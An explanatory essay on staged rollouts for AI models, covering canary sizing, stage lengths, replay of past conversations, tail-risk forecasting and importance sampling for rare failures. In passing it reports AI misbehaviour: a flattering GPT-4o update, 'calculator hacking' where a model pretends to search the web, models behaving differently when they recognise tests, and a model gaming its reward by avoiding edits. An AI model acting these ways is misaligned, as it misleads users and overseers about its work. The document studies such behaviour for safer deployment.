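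Operators can deal with later triggers by giving every configuration or policy change its own canary. After the outage, Google promised to spread global data gradually and to put changes to critical software behind feature flags that are off by default. It says a flag would have revealed the fault in staging, the test environment used before release. Adding a tool to a language model, changing its standing instructions or extending its memory would each need a new canary. These canaries take time and can only test combinations that already exist.

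### Failures that appear only at scale

In December 2024, all of OpenAI's services went down after it installed new monitoring software on its server clusters. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) explains that every server in a cluster began making requests to the system that manages the cluster, and that each request took more work in larger clusters. OpenAI had tested the software in a smaller environment and found no problem. If each of N servers makes requests that take work proportional to N, the total load is proportional to N², so a test cluster with a tenth of the servers would have only a hundredth of the load.

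The failure was also delayed because servers kept using stored addresses to find each other, and these expired over about 20 minutes. OpenAI changed all its clusters within 29 minutes, so the rollout was almost complete before the damage became clear. Testing the change in one large cluster for more than 20 minutes first would probably have revealed the fault, but changing 1% of the servers in every cluster might not have.

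Meta therefore uses an entire data-centre region as a canary. Meta's *Limiting the Blast Radius* says the company has more than 20 regions and can lose one without disrupting its major products. Its system sends a new configuration to a randomly chosen region for ten minutes and blocks it if the region shows signs of a catastrophic outage. Meta credits this check with preventing at least half a dozen major outages in its first couple of years. The method works because Meta can move users to another region when one fails, but moving them does not undo the harm of dangerous advice. Ten minutes is also too short to detect the gradual regressions that *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) calls "slow burns", which become visible only after hours of traffic.

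Large effects can also spread to the baseline, because the two versions often share databases and networks. If the new version overloads a shared database and both versions start failing 2% of requests, the difference between their failure rates is zero. Google therefore recommends checking metrics against absolute limits as well as comparing the two versions.

Memory creates a similar problem in language models. OpenAI has introduced "safety summaries", short notes about signs of danger that a model writes and ChatGPT can use in later conversations. If a new version of the note-writing model left a suicide threat out of its notes, and the old chat model handled the next conversation, the resulting dangerous advice would count as a baseline failure. Keeping each user's notes and conversations within one arm would prevent this.

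### Choosing the canary's traffic deliberately

Engineers who know which groups matter can stratify the canary by choosing a fixed share of users or requests from each group. Useful groups include languages, hardware types and sessions that resume after a break. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Colyer, 2015) describes a release system that could already select users by region, device or whether they were new.

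Taking the same share of every group doesn't help much with the smallest groups, since 1% of 50 users is less than one user. The canary has to take a larger share of them. In the earlier example, a version gives dangerous advice in reply to one in a hundred messages with signs of suicidal thinking, and a 1% canary needs six days for a 95% chance of at least one such reply. If the canary takes 10% of these messages and 1% of all others, it receives 500 messages of this kind a day instead of 50 and reaches the same chance in about 14 hours, while its total traffic grows by less than half a percent.

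The team then has to reweight the results. If the canary receives a fraction f_h of group h's traffic and records x_h failures in that group, the estimated number of failures after full release, over the same period, is the sum of x_h / f_h across all groups. Five failures a day among the oversampled messages represent 5 / 0.10 = 50 a day in the full service. Dividing the five failures by the canary's total traffic and scaling up would give an estimate of about 500. For a fixed amount of canary traffic, the reweighted estimate is most precise when the fraction taken from each group is proportional to the square root of its failure rate. If one group fails 100 times as often as another, the best fraction for it is ten times as large.

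Reweighting works only if the team knows how likely each request was to enter the canary. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and 9% of its answers did not fully meet the company's standard. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and says the error rates do not represent average live traffic. To convert the 9% into a number of failures a day, a team would need to know how common such conversations are.

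Oversampling also does not help detect failures outside the chosen group. After a clean day in the example, the upper limit on failures among messages with signs of suicidal thinking falls from 300 a day to 30, but the limit for all other traffic is still 300. The classifier that selects the messages will miss some people in crisis, and the canary will receive only 1% of their messages. The operator must also check which model receives sensitive conversations. OpenAI redirects some of them to safer models, so a canary of the usual model may receive fewer than the overall figures suggest.

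Longer stages are a simpler remedy. A stage of exactly one week includes every day of the week once, while a ten-day stage may include one weekend or two. A service with monthly peaks, such as an accounting assistant, would need a month-long stage. A canary cannot practically run long enough to cover every election or sporting event, so engineers have to simulate the load from those events.

One ethical objection to oversampling people in crisis is that it deliberately gives an unproven model to those a bad answer could harm most, who are in a poor position to agree to a trial. In the example, the canary would give five dangerous answers a day instead of one every two days. But leaving these people out of the canary would not protect them, because they would all receive the new version at full release, when it would give 50 such answers a day.

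If the team notices the first dangerous answer and stops the canary immediately, the expected number of victims is one whether the canary takes 1% or 10% of these messages. If stopping takes two days, the canary gives about a further ten dangerous answers at 10%, compared with about one at 1%. Oversampling is therefore hard to justify when the team relies on complaints that arrive weeks later. It is easier to justify if the new version has already done at least as well as the old one on difficult test conversations and reviewers read flagged answers within hours.

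## Choosing the size, length and stages of a rollout

If a team notices every failure and starts rolling back at the first one, the new version causes one failure before the alarm, whether it receives 1% of traffic or all of it. The canary share determines how long that first failure takes to arrive and how many more follow while people react.

### What the canary share changes

Let N be the daily traffic and D the delay, in days, between the alarm and the end of the rollback. The new version handles f × N × D responses during the delay, so the expected number of failures is

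failures until the alarm + f × N × p × D

The following table is for the example service, with an alarm at the first failure and a two-hour delay.

| Failure rate p | Average wait for the first failure at 1% | The same at 100% | Expected failures at 1% | The same at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 minutes | 9 seconds | 9.3 | 834 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4 hours | 86 seconds | 1.8 | 84 |
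| 1 in 100,000 | 1 day | 14 minutes | 1.1 | 9.3 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 days | 2.4 hours | 1.01 | 1.8 |

A small canary prevents hundreds of failures if the defect is common, but less than one on average if the failure rate is one in a million. The canary's share of traffic makes a real difference only if the full service would produce more than about one failure during the delay.

The number of failures before the alarm depends on the alarm rule, not on the share of traffic the new version gets. If the alarm goes off at the first detected failure and the detector catches half of all failures, the new version produces two on average before the alarm. If the team instead compares failure counts with a baseline of equal size, detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 in 100,000 takes 2 million responses per arm. The new version produces about 40 failures in those responses, which take 20 days to collect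 at a share of 1% and ten hours at 50%.

The size of the share matters more when developers react slowly to a failure. OpenAI completed the rollback of its flattering GPT-4o update about four days after the full release. The three Claude Code changes that Anthropic reversed in spring 2026 had been live for 4, 15 and 34 days. During a 15-day delay, a one-in-a-million failure would occur another 150 times at full release, but 1.5 times at a share of 1%.

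A canary can't protect anyone from a failure that is intolerable even once, because the team learns of the failure only after it has done harm. Sending a smaller share of traffic to the new version only delays the first failure. For such failures, the team needs evidence gathered without exposing anyone, such as by replaying recorded traffic before release, or limits on what the new version can do.

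### A plan with three stages

Suppose the example service gives the new version 1% of traffic on the first day, 10% on the second and 50% on the third. The table shows the chance that the failure has occurred at least once by the end of each stage.

| End of stage | Responses so far | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.1 million | over 99.9% | 67% | 10% |
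| 50% | 6.1 million | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 46% |

Nearly all the evidence about rare failures comes from the last stage. The first stage contributes less than 2% of the responses and mainly serves to expose common defects while few responses are affected. About a third of the time, a one-in-a-million failure first occurs during the stage that sends 50% of traffic to the new version. A failure with a rate of 1 in 10 million goes unseen throughout the rollout more often than not, and occurs about once a day after the rollout ends.

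Published rules of thumb differ mainly in whether they include such a large stage. Google's *Testing for Reliability* recommends starting with 0.1% of traffic and multiplying the share by ten every 24 hours, while changing the location of the upgraded servers. In the example service, that gives a 67% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure before full release. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes an example plan at Uber with one-day stages of 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% before full release. Uber's plan would raise the chance to 99.95%.

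Adding up results from stages of different sizes can mislead. Suppose the new version is no more dangerous than the old one, but both give dangerous answers twice as often on Saturday as on Friday, at 2 per 100,000 responses instead of 1. The new version receives 1% of traffic on Friday and 50% on Saturday. Over the two days, it gives 101 dangerous answers in 5.1 million responses, or 2.0 per 100,000. The old version gives 199 in 14.9 million, or 1.3 per 100,000. The new version looks about 50% worse only because most of its traffic came on Saturday. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Zhao and colleagues avoid it by using a control group of the same size as the canary at every stage before full release. Comparing the versions within each day also works.

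### Choosing stages from a tolerable failure rate

A team can choose the size and length of a rollout by listing the kinds of failure it worries about and deciding how many of each it would tolerate per day after full release. If it would tolerate d failures of one kind per day, then by the rule of three the canary needs to run without such a failure until its share of traffic multiplied by the number of days reaches 3/d. The categories and limits below are only illustrations.

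| Kind of failure | Tolerable number after full release | Time at 1% | Time at 10% | Time at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable formatting | 1,000 a day | 7 hours | 43 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Wrong advice about a purchase | 100 a day | 3 days | 7 hours | 86 minutes |
| Private data shown to another user | 10 a day | 30 days | 3 days | 14 hours |
| Dangerous advice in a crisis | 1 a day | 300 days | 30 days | 6 days |
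| Deletion of a customer's database | 1 a year | 300 years | 30 years | 6 years |

The most severe failure that a rollout can realistically test for determines its total length. In this table, that failure is dangerous advice in a crisis, which takes six days to test for at 50%. No rollout can test for the failure in the last row.

The delay D limits how fast the share can rise. After T days at share f₁ without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/(f₁ × N × T). If the team then moves to share f₂, the expected number of failures during a later delay is at most

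f₂ × N × D × 3/(f₁ × N × T) = 3 × (f₂/f₁) × (D/T)

The traffic N cancels, so the result doesn't depend on the size of the service. With one-day stages that each multiply the share by ten, the limit is 2.5 failures if rolling back takes two hours and 30 if it takes a day. If a team needs a day to roll back and wants to keep the limit to three failures, it has to hold each stage for k days before multiplying the share by k, such as ten days at 1% before moving to 10%.

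This assumes that failures grow in proportion to traffic. Google warns that some faults grow faster, for example when one user's request damages data that other users' requests read later. Suppose the failure rate per hour is proportional to traffic raised to the power U, and traffic grows continuously by a factor of e in every period K. If C failures have occurred so far and they now arrive at a rate R, then

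U = R × K / C

When traffic grows tenfold a day, K is 10 hours and 25 minutes. If there have been 30 failures and six more arrive every hour, U is about 2.1. Going from 10% to 100% of traffic would then multiply the failures by more than 100. Estimating U requires dozens of failures, so a team can't use it as a warning of a rare one.

*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes an algorithm that sizes the stages of a rollout from a risk budget instead of a schedule. The team sets a limit on the harm the whole rollout may cause and an acceptable probability of exceeding it. The algorithm divides this probability among the stages and makes each stage as large as the earlier results allow. The team can also reserve part of the budget for later stages, which is useful if it expects to modify the release during the rollout.

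Their main model assumes normally distributed outcomes, which suits revenue better than a failure that usually doesn't occur at all. The same idea works with a Beta prior. Suppose a team allows ten failures, accepts a 5% chance of exceeding that number over four stages, and starts from Beta(1, 100,000). It learns about failures only at the end of each stage. After n clean responses, the probability of more than ten failures in the next m is about

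[m / (100,000 + n + m)]^11

With four stages and an overall limit of 5%, each stage may carry a probability of 1 − 0.95^(1/4), or 1.3%. Solving for m gives one-day stages of 2%, 6%, 19% and 59% of traffic, as long as none contains a failure. Each stage without a failure allows the next to be about three times as large.

If the team allows no failures, the exponent falls from 11 to 1. The whole rollout can then contain only about 5,300 responses, which the service produces in 45 seconds. Dividing them into more stages doesn't change this total.

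### Documented practice

Microsoft runs its controlled experiments in successive groups of users called rings, for which Xia and colleagues recommend the following lengths and criteria.

| Ring | Users | Length | What the team looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfood (developers and volunteers) | under 100 to several hundred | days to a week | crashes or bugs that move a key metric by more than about 10% |
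| Internal (employees) | hundreds to thousands | up to a week | the same, and no fall in use |
| Insiders (outside volunteers) | tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | smaller harmful changes, and signs that the feature works |
| Production | hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | whether the feature is worth keeping |

Xia and colleagues found that key metrics moved significantly in the two internal rings in 35% of the Office rollouts they examined. The change was visible within three days in 79% of those cases and by the seventh day in the rest. Extending the rollouts from seven days to 14 would have added only about 20% more users and, they estimate, revealed significant changes in another 3% of rollouts. They conclude that seven days is usually enough.

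Running a canary stage for longer helps much more with detecting rare failures than common ones. If each response has the same small chance of failing, a second week doubles the number of responses and nearly doubles the chance of seeing the failure, even if few new users join.

The rings would also contribute very unequally to the chance of detecting a failure. Suppose the example service has 2.5 million users who each send four messages a day. Its first three rings are two internal rings of 300 and 3,000 users and a ring of 100,000 Insiders, and half of each ring gets the new version. After a week in each internal ring, the chance of having seen at least one one-in-a-million failure is 4.5%. Two more weeks with the Insiders raise it to 94%, if these volunteers resemble the other users.

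Google's workbook advises a longer canary when requests are varied and a shorter one when traffic is heavy, and sets no fixed duration. Once a team has results from earlier canaries, the workbook suggests basing the settings on how often canaries typically fail, rather than on the worst case. This advice is practical for outages but risky for severe failures, because the failures recorded in past canaries are mostly defects common enough for a canary to catch.

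AI developers have published less detail. OpenAI does not say how many users tried the GPT-4o update before its launch or for how long, and Anthropic gives no sizes or times for the gradual rollouts it has promised. GitLab's *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide* calls for releasing a new model first to the team that works on AI coding, then to all employees and then to all users, with an option to exempt selected customers. In June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of trusted partners, and 9to5Mac reported that general release would follow on 9 July. Outsiders can't calculate the power of any of these rollouts without knowing how many responses each stage contained.

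### How release frequency limits the evidence

The count restarts with each new version. In the table, the example service is assumed to run one 1% canary at a time, with each canary lasting until the next release.

| Time between releases | Responses per canary | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure | Upper limit after a clean canary, in failures a day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
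| 6 weeks | 4.2 million | 98.5% | 7 |
| 1 week | 700,000 | 50% | 43 |
| 1 day | 100,000 | 9.5% | 300 |
| 5 hours | 21,000 | 2% | 1,400 |
| 72 minutes | 5,000 | 0.5% | 6,000 |

The last row corresponds to 20 releases a day, Google's example of continuous deployment. The five-hour row is also realistic. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an automated pipeline at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The pipeline collects users' reactions to the current model, adjusts the model's weights, runs a set of tests and deploys the updated model if the tests show no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day.

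Even if such a version received all of the example service's traffic for its five hours in use, it would produce only 2.1 million responses. If it had a failure that occurs on average once per million responses, it would have a 12% chance of being replaced before the failure occurred.

Large model releases are less frequent, but they also leave little time for a canary. OpenAI's release notes list a new coding model on 5 February 2026 and an update to another model five days later. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that models have a half-life of six weeks in data from the web-hosting company Vercel, and that most AI traffic goes to models less than two months old. A 30-day canary would take up most of that half-life.

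Frequent releases also allow gradual deterioration. If each of 20 versions raises the rate of dangerous advice by 5%, the last gives such advice 2.65 times as often as the original, but comparing each version with its predecessor would almost never reveal the increase. Jackson and colleagues report a similar drift in an ordinary metric. Their model learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. They noticed the change through monitoring and corrected the reward. For severe failures, teams can keep an old version as a fixed reference and compare every new version with it.

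It isn't clear that releasing less often would help. Google favours small, frequent releases because each contains fewer changes, which makes the cause of a defect easier to find and the release easier to reverse. If the number of new faults depends on the total amount of change, dividing the same change among more releases doesn't add faults, though it does leave less evidence about each version.

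A team could release ordinary code daily and reserve long canaries for changes to the model, its instructions or its tools. The long canary would overlap with other canaries, which Google strongly advises against because the results can contaminate each other. Zhao and colleagues, however, run many rollouts in parallel, each with its own control group. For a rare severe failure, the overlap is probably the smaller problem as long as the system assigns users to each rollout independently.

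### When evidence carries over between versions

The count does not always have to restart from zero. Google's *Testing for Reliability* says that past reliability predicts future reliability only if the system has not changed, or if engineers can confidently describe every change and allow for the uncertainty it adds.

The second condition can be stated mathematically. If an update changes the response to at most a fraction u of requests, it can raise the failure rate by at most u. Adding a button to the app may change none of the model's responses, in which case u is zero and the old evidence still applies in full. If an update adds a tool that the model uses in one of every 10,000 requests, the old evidence still applies to the other 9,999, and the canary can concentrate on requests that use the tool. Retraining can change almost every response, so u can be close to 1, which makes the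 limit too loose to be useful.

The GPT-4o update is a reason not to rely on the argument that a retrained model is similar to the old one. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and one of the lessons it drew afterwards was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch." Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the model's flattery.

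Results from many similar versions can be pooled to estimate the pipeline's average failure rate, but the next version can still have a fault that none of the others had. Suppose the example service has replaced its model every five hours for 30 days, and none of its 300 million responses contained the failure. The average failure rate across those 144 versions is then probably below 1 in 100 million. If each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault, a company that releases every five hours still has an 83% chance of introducing at least one within a year. With weekly releases and the same risk per update, the chance is 5%.

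### The cost of waiting

A long canary also keeps most users on the old model, even though the new one may be safer. Suppose that, at full traffic, the old model gives 100 dangerous answers a day and the new one would give 50. Keeping the new model at 1% of traffic for 30 days then leads to about 1,500 more dangerous answers than releasing it to everyone immediately.

Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the update introduced a different severe failure, with a rate of one in a million, and that rolling back takes a day. After an immediate full release, this failure would occur about ten more times during the rollback. The 30-day canary would prevent most of these, but because there is only a 5% chance that the fault exists, it prevents only about 0.5 failures on average. This benefit justifies the delay only if the new failure is roughly 3,000 times as harmful as a dangerous answer. If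 the company would take 15 days to notice and reverse the failure, that threshold falls to between 200 and 300 times.

The three-day plan does better. It results in about 120 additional dangerous answers instead of 1,500 and provides about four fifths of the protection if the team pauses the rollout at the first failure. When a team expects the new version to be safer, a few days at larger shares are usually better than a month at 1%.

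In *SQR*, Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) make a similar argument about revenue at LinkedIn. An average experiment there went through four stages of about six days each, and employees often kept a small stage running in the hope that the results would become significant. If a new feature reduces revenue by 1%, running it for two weeks at 10% of traffic loses more revenue than running it for two days at 50%, because the first is equivalent to 1.4 days at full traffic and the second to 1 day. The longer test is also too weak to detect the loss. Xu and colleagues recommend moving to 50%, where the comparison is most precise, as soon as the risk appears small, and staying there for at least a week.

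Companies have commercial reasons to emphasise the harm caused by delay. OpenAI objected to making the government-requested preview of GPT-5.6 a permanent practice, partly because such previews keep the best tools from users and businesses. The argument against delay is strongest when the old version has a known, serious defect. A team with an urgent security fix can keep a short first stage, which would still expose a broken build within minutes, and skip the weeks it would need to look for a one-in-a-million failure.

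## Finding rare failures before or beside live exposure

The example canary needs 30 days to have a good chance of encountering a one-in-a-million failure because only 1% of traffic reaches the new version. A team can collect the new version's answers much faster if it doesn't have to show them to users.

### Duplicated traffic

The service can send the new version a copy of each request, give the user the old version's answer, and check the new version's answer before discarding it. Engineers call this shadowing or traffic mirroring. If the example service copies all its traffic, the new version answers 10 million requests a day, and a one-in-a-million failure has a 95% chance of occurring within about seven hours.

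Copying all requests roughly doubles the computing bill and doesn't reduce the reviewing. At the earlier classifier's 0.1% false-positive rate, reading the false flags from 3 million answers takes 150 hours, whether the answers are collected over a month or in one morning.

Both versions answer the same requests, so differences between users can't bias the comparison. But users never see the new answers and can't complain about them, so a classifier or a reviewer has to find every failure. Because the conversation continues from the old version's answer, failures that need several consecutive answers from the new version can't occur, just as in a canary that assigns each request separately.

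Duplicating traffic works best for models that only answer questions and worst for systems that keep records or act on the world. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and both versions do it, the company pays twice. Engineers can block the new version's payments, but an agent that receives an error message will behave differently from then on. They can also give the new version its own database, but this soon differs from the real one, because an order that the user cancelled through the old version may still be open there. Even a new version that only reads data puts extra load on shared systems and can slow down the old one.

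### Replaying past conversations

Replay gives similar evidence before the candidate model is connected to the live service. Williams and colleagues tested it at OpenAI under the name "deployment simulation". They drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after software had removed identifying details. They kept each conversation through the chosen message and had the candidate model write the next answer.

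A program then searches the new answers for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet. For each known kind, another model with fixed instructions grades the answers, and the share it marks as failures is the forecast. After release, the same grader measures the same share in live traffic, so the team can check the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. It tracked 20 kinds of failure, including lying about tools and unsafe help with self-harm. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so a failure that only an attachment can trigger would not have appeared.

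The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

Across these three releases, the live rate of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases that could be compared with OpenAI's usual test. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%). The usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models fail, predicted it in seven (54%). Three of its six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so the test could not show a change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

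OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast of a rate was off by a factor of 1.5, but the largest errors can be roughly ten times that. For unsafe help with self-harm or suicide, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 5.5 per 100,000 answers and the live rate was 3.7, which would mean 370 such answers a day in the example service. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the live rate was 35.2, 21 times as high.

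A much simpler forecast is that the new model will fail as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the live rate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on average. A team mainly needs a forecast for the failure rates that a release changes, though, and the simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold.

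To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The largest errors remained, so the errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and live environments rather than from the use of older conversations. If the simulated environment had matched the live one exactly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test, which matters if the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of live conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of conventional tests as tests.

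### How rare a failure replay can find

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In the example service, a failure at that rate would happen 50 times a day after full release. A one-day canary has a 39% chance of including at least one such failure, and a six-day canary has a 95% chance.

This floor seems to reflect the size of OpenAI's samples. A simulation of 200,000 responses provides only as many answers as the example canary does in two days, although it harms nobody. A larger simulation can lower the floor. Matching the 30-day canary takes 3 million past messages, which the example service receives in less than a third of a day. If generating and grading an answer costs one cent, the test costs $30,000.

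However, a simulated answer is weaker evidence than a live one. Three million simulated answers without a failure put the upper limit on the simulated failure rate at 1 in 1,000,000. If the team allows for a live rate ten times as high as the simulated one, the limit on the live rate is 1 in 100,000, the same as after three days of the 1% canary without a failure. With that allowance, a simulation of this size can replace the first three days of a canary but not the whole month.

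Finding a kind of failure that nobody has listed takes more cases. Williams and colleagues searched 700,000 live GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds and found none. They assumed that their search would reliably detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only those with a rate above about 1 in 35,000, or 286 failures a day in the example service. Their search of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common.

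Outsiders can run a weaker version of the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to publication. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) covers more models, and 95% of its forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for the failures most closely connected with agents. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages and 3% were just a single greeting.

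### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Replay usually produces one answer per request and records only whether that answer failed. A team learns more by running the same request many times to estimate its chance of failure.

Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Their method estimates it for each query in a test set, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful text directly from the model. It then converts each probability p_i into a score:

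ψ_i = −ln(−ln p_i)

A higher score means a riskier query. The method takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. If one query in n has a score of at least ψ, the line is

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

To forecast a larger deployment, one puts in a larger n and solves for the score and then the probability:

ψ = −(ln n + b) / a

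p = e^(−e^(−ψ))

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, these values follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the upper tail of the scores forms a straight line.

Suppose a team tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1%, and the tenth riskiest has 0.1%. Fitting the line to these two points instead of all ten gives a = −5.68 and b = −15.58.

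| One query in | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% | measured |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% | measured |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% | forecast |

The riskiest of 100,000 live queries would therefore produce the failure about one time in eight, although no query in the test did so more than one time in a hundred. Based on the same line, about one query in 51,000 would have an elicitation probability above 10%.

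Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off.

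Underestimates are the dangerous errors. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. It also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, with an average error of five percentage points.

Sampling can take a lot of compute. To measure an elicitation probability of 0.1% to within about 60% of its true value, a team needs around 10,000 answers to the query. For 1,000 queries, that is 10 million answers, as many as the example service gives in a day. The team can avoid most of this sampling by dropping queries that clearly won't be among the top ten. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided it by calculating the probability of one fixed sentence, but this misses answers that give the same instructions in other words.

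The forecast assumes that the test queries and the live queries come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt to the new model and users who find new uses for it both break this assumption. A random sample can also contain too few of the requests that matter. Of 1,000 messages drawn at random from the example service, probably no more than one would show signs of suicidal thinking, so the ten highest scores would provide little evidence of how the model treats people in crisis. Drawing all 1,000 from such messages would be better. The service receives about 150,000 of them a month, and extrapolating from 1,000 to 150,000 is within the range that Jones and colleagues tested.

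### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed by making the failure more common and then correcting for it. The team creates an altered model that fails more often, collects its answers, and gives each one a weight. If P(x) is the probability that the real model writes answer x, and Q(x) is the probability that the altered model does, the estimate from k answers is

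p ≈ (1/k) × the sum of P(x) / Q(x) over all answers that contain the failure

Suppose the real model gives a dangerous answer to a certain request once in 10,000 times and the altered model does so once in 10. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 are dangerous. If each of those is 1,000 times less likely under the real model, its weight is 0.001, and the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the real model would have only a 5% chance of containing a dangerous one.

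An early study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), applied the idea to inputs. It estimated how often random text from a specified source would make a very small model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). The true probabilities, measured with about 4 billion runs, were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling usually did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both did better than plain sampling. But if the search used in importance sampling finds no input that triggers the output, the method wrongly estimates the probability as zero.

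That makes a zero estimate hard to interpret. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the best method depends on how heavily the scoring penalises each kind of error. A method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalised heavily, as they probably should be for severe failures.

Later work moved from single tokens to whole answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made five small open models less likely to refuse by adding a signal to their internal activity. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also showed that one answer per request is a poor safety test, since Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least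 once in 10,000 attempts.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead retrain the model to produce the event, without needing any examples of it. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the training. They tested small models and events whose true probability could be established separately, such as the appearance of particular tokens. A severe failure such as deleting a customer's database is harder to define and involves many more steps.

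All these methods can underestimate the risk if the altered model fails in different ways from the real one. For example, if the real model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice but the altered model gives only insults, the sample may contain no dangerous medical advice, and the estimate won't show that it is missing. The methods of Angell, Yang and their colleagues also need access to the model's weights, which a company that rents its model from someone else doesn't have.

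Even a precise estimate for one request doesn't give the live failure rate. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request, without trying to trick the target model, the risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

A team that wants the live rate therefore has to average over many real requests. If one request in 10,000 has a 1% chance of causing a failure and the rest have none, the overall failure rate is one in a million. The team would need about 30,000 requests to be likely to include a risky one, and about 300 answers to each request to reveal the risk. That makes 9 million answers, whereas answering 3 million different requests once each would work as well. If an altered model raises the risk from 1% to 10%,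 about 30 answers per request are enough, or 900,000 in total. Sampling the same request repeatedly saves work only if the team can make the failure more common or already knows which requests are risky.

### Adversarial testing

Testers can also search for requests that make the model fail, either by hand or with another model that keeps revising its attempts. This can reveal failures that random traffic would take years to produce.

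But as Yang and colleagues point out, finding such a request doesn't show how often the failure happens. Suppose testers discover that the model gives dangerous advice 20% of the time when someone describes a crisis in the form of song lyrics. If one request in 100,000 takes this form, the failure rate is 2 in a million, and the example service would give 20 such answers a day. If only one request in 100 million does, the service would give one such answer every 50 days.

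The team can estimate how common such requests are by searching its records for similar ones, without generating any new answers. The example service keeps about 300 million messages a month, enough to measure the share of even very rare requests if the search makes few mistakes.

A good result on difficult prompts is also weak evidence of a low live failure rate. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on OpenAI's difficult prompts about non-violent crime fell from 7.7% to zero, but the live rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 answers. A forecast based on the prompts put the live rate at 0.7 per 100,000. Presumably the developers had fixed the cases they were testing, while users continued to find others.

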